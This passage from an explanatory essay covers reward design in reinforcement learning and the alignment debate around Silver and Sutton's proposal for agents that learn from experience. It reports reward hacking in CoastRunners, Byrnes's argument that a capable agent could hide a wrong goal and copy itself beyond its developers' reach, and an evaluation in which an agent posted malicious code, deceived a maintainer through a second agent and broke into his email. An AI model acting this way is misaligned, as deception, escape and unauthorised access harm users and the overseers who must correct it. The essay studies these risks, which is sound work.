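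Their other concern is safety. The pebble collector resembles the superintelligent system in a well-known thought experiment, which is told to make as many paperclips as possible and enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to do so. Vamplew and colleagues want people to review how a system trades one objective against another and adjust it when it goes wrong. They acknowledge that this might not be enough to control a system more intelligent than its overseers, because the system could deceive them.

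### When a reward can express a preference

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. This is a different claim from "Reward is enough". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly when the hypothesis is true.

They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. Since results are often uncertain, the preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of two histories. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward can express these preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

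| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Someone cannot compare justice with mercy at all |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change the choice | A courier wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average emissions below a limit |
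| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | A passenger refuses any extra risk of a crash, however small, to save time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but not reverse it | Someone wants a different breakfast from yesterday's |

The passenger's preference shows why continuity matters. Suppose the taxi's reward is +1 for arriving early, 0 for arriving late, and −R for a crash. If driving faster guarantees an early arrival except for a probability q of crashing, its expected reward is

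(1 − q) − qR

This is positive whenever q is below 1/(1 + R). If R is a million, the taxi will still drive faster when the risk of a crash is less than about one in a million. A larger R lowers this limit but never brings it to zero, so no reward can represent the passenger's refusal exactly. In practice, a large penalty may be close enough, since anyone who takes a taxi accepts some risk.

The courier's preference breaks independence because the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms a day. One route earns £50 and emits 10 kilograms, and another earns £80 and emits 14, so the courier has to choose the first. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the courier drives the chosen route or a short one that earns £20 and emits 2 kilograms. The averages become £35 and 6 kilograms with the first route, and £50 and 8 kilograms with the second. Both routes now meet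 the limit, so the courier prefers the second, which earns more.

The first four conditions, which come from the economic theory of rational choice, ensure that every complete history has a utility. The fifth lets the designer divide that utility into rewards for single steps. If t is a step and h is the history that follows it, then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step. For AlphaZero, γ is always 1 and r is 0 until the game ends, so u is the outcome of the game.

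The formula cannot represent a preference for a different breakfast each day. If toast tomorrow is worth more than porridge after one breakfast today, it can't be worth less than porridge after a different breakfast today, because γ is never negative. The designer can allow for this preference by including the previous day's breakfast in the information that determines the reward, much as AlphaZero's input includes the number of times a position has been repeated.

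*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that rewards for single steps cannot express some tasks, and gave efficient methods for checking whether a given task is one of them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that assuming the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

These results matter most to designers who want a particular kind of behaviour. "Reward is enough" requires only that some reward lead to intelligence, and counting pebbles meets all five conditions. For the reasons Turner gives, a program may not pursue a goal even if its reward expresses that goal perfectly.

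### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a plan for building such agents. They acknowledge that programs like AlphaZero did not move beyond simulations with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language models cover far more tasks because they learn from human writing, but Silver and Sutton argue that imitation alone is unlikely to take them far beyond what people already know.

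They propose agents that learn continually from their own actions over months or years, plan by predicting the effects of those actions, and receive what they call grounded rewards. A grounded reward measures the results of an action. If an expert marks a cake recipe after reading it, the reward depends on the expert's judgement before anyone has baked the cake. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded, even though it still comes from a person. Other examples are exam results for a language tutor and the measured strength of a new material.

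No single measurement could guide a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that users can adjust. A neural network would choose and combine measurements to suit the user's request, then learn from how satisfied the user was. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked.

Suppose a fitness assistant gives equal weight to sleep and steps. It recommends running at dawn, which raises the user's step score by 3 and lowers the sleep score by 2, for a reward of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5. The user complains of exhaustion, and the system raises the weight on sleep to 0.7. The same advice now earns 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, so the assistant learns to recommend something else.

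Silver and Sutton think this kind of correction could stop a paperclip-making agent when people became concerned, long before it used up the world's resources. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes works full-time on the alignment of agents trained this way. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that they could become far more capable than people, but argues that Silver and Sutton have no workable plan for making them care about human welfare.

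In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program collected points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. Today, developers can respond to such a failure by changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. An agent with the wrong goal would then have a reason to hide that goal, and to copy itself somewhere its developers could not switch it off.

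Byrnes argues that an adjustable reward doesn't solve this if every available setting is dangerous. A sufficiently powerful agent rewarded for a user's heart rate and step count might force the user to exercise under threat of death. Combining a hundred such measurements would allow more settings, but Byrnes believes they would all lead to something similar.

Byrnes also warns against taking comfort from the friendly behaviour of language models, which comes largely from imitating people. An agent that learned almost entirely from reward would not learn kindness this way. It would understand what people want, but treat this as information to use in its plans.

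Silver and Sutton offer a partial answer, since they expect agents to notice signs of human distress and change their behaviour. Byrnes thinks such additions are inadequate, because the agent could look for ways to satisfy the new condition without doing what people intended. Rewarding only short-term results would be safer but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway before they could build extremely capable agents. Byrnes replied that developers will probably keep fixing the failures they can see, which would not help with an agent that conceals its aims.

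Byrnes gives examples to support the claim that every setting is dangerous, but does not prove it. The argument also applies mainly to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reward, and less to systems that begin as language models. Byrnes thinks that a safe reward probably exists, perhaps one modelled on human social instincts, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

### Learning without human data outside games

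Mathematics provides some of the best evidence for Silver and Sutton's approach. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Absolute Zero trained without human-written tasks, but it too built on human work, because it started from a model that had learned from human text.

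A computer can quickly check a proof or a program, just as it can check who won a game. Other kinds of experience take longer to collect. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first training run. If each had been a one-day laboratory experiment, done one at a time, the run would have taken more than 13,000 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that new drugs will still need lengthy trials, and suggest that such delays may usefully slow AI's self-improvement.

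Tasks that involve other people raise a different problem. Self-play alone may not teach a program human conventions, and it did not in Hanabi and Diplomacy. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes a related point in reply to Silver and Sutton. It agrees that agents should learn from real events, but argues that an account built on reward leaves out how much people learn from one another through language.

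Silver is now testing the approach commercially through his London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes it as an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning it rejects large language models as the route to more capable AI. In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply the Nvidia chips on which it plans to build "superlearners" that learn by reinforcement.

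*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that the company was worth $5 billion and wanted to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Three of the six recruits, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. None of the six founded the company, as *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) points out. The money and the recruits show that investors and experienced researchers take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works outside games.

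### High scores and real help

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, spoke in Toronto in November 2026 about the dangers of current training. In *'Sock puppets'*, an article in Forbes Australia, Field (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Field, he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton are both concerned that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

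Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

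Grounded rewards would not necessarily prevent this kind of behaviour. A maintainer's decision to accept code is a real, measurable consequence, but an agent rewarded for it would earn as much by deceiving the maintainer as by writing good code. The reward would also have to depend on how the agent got the code accepted.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under human control, and he hopes AI systems will themselves help find a solution.
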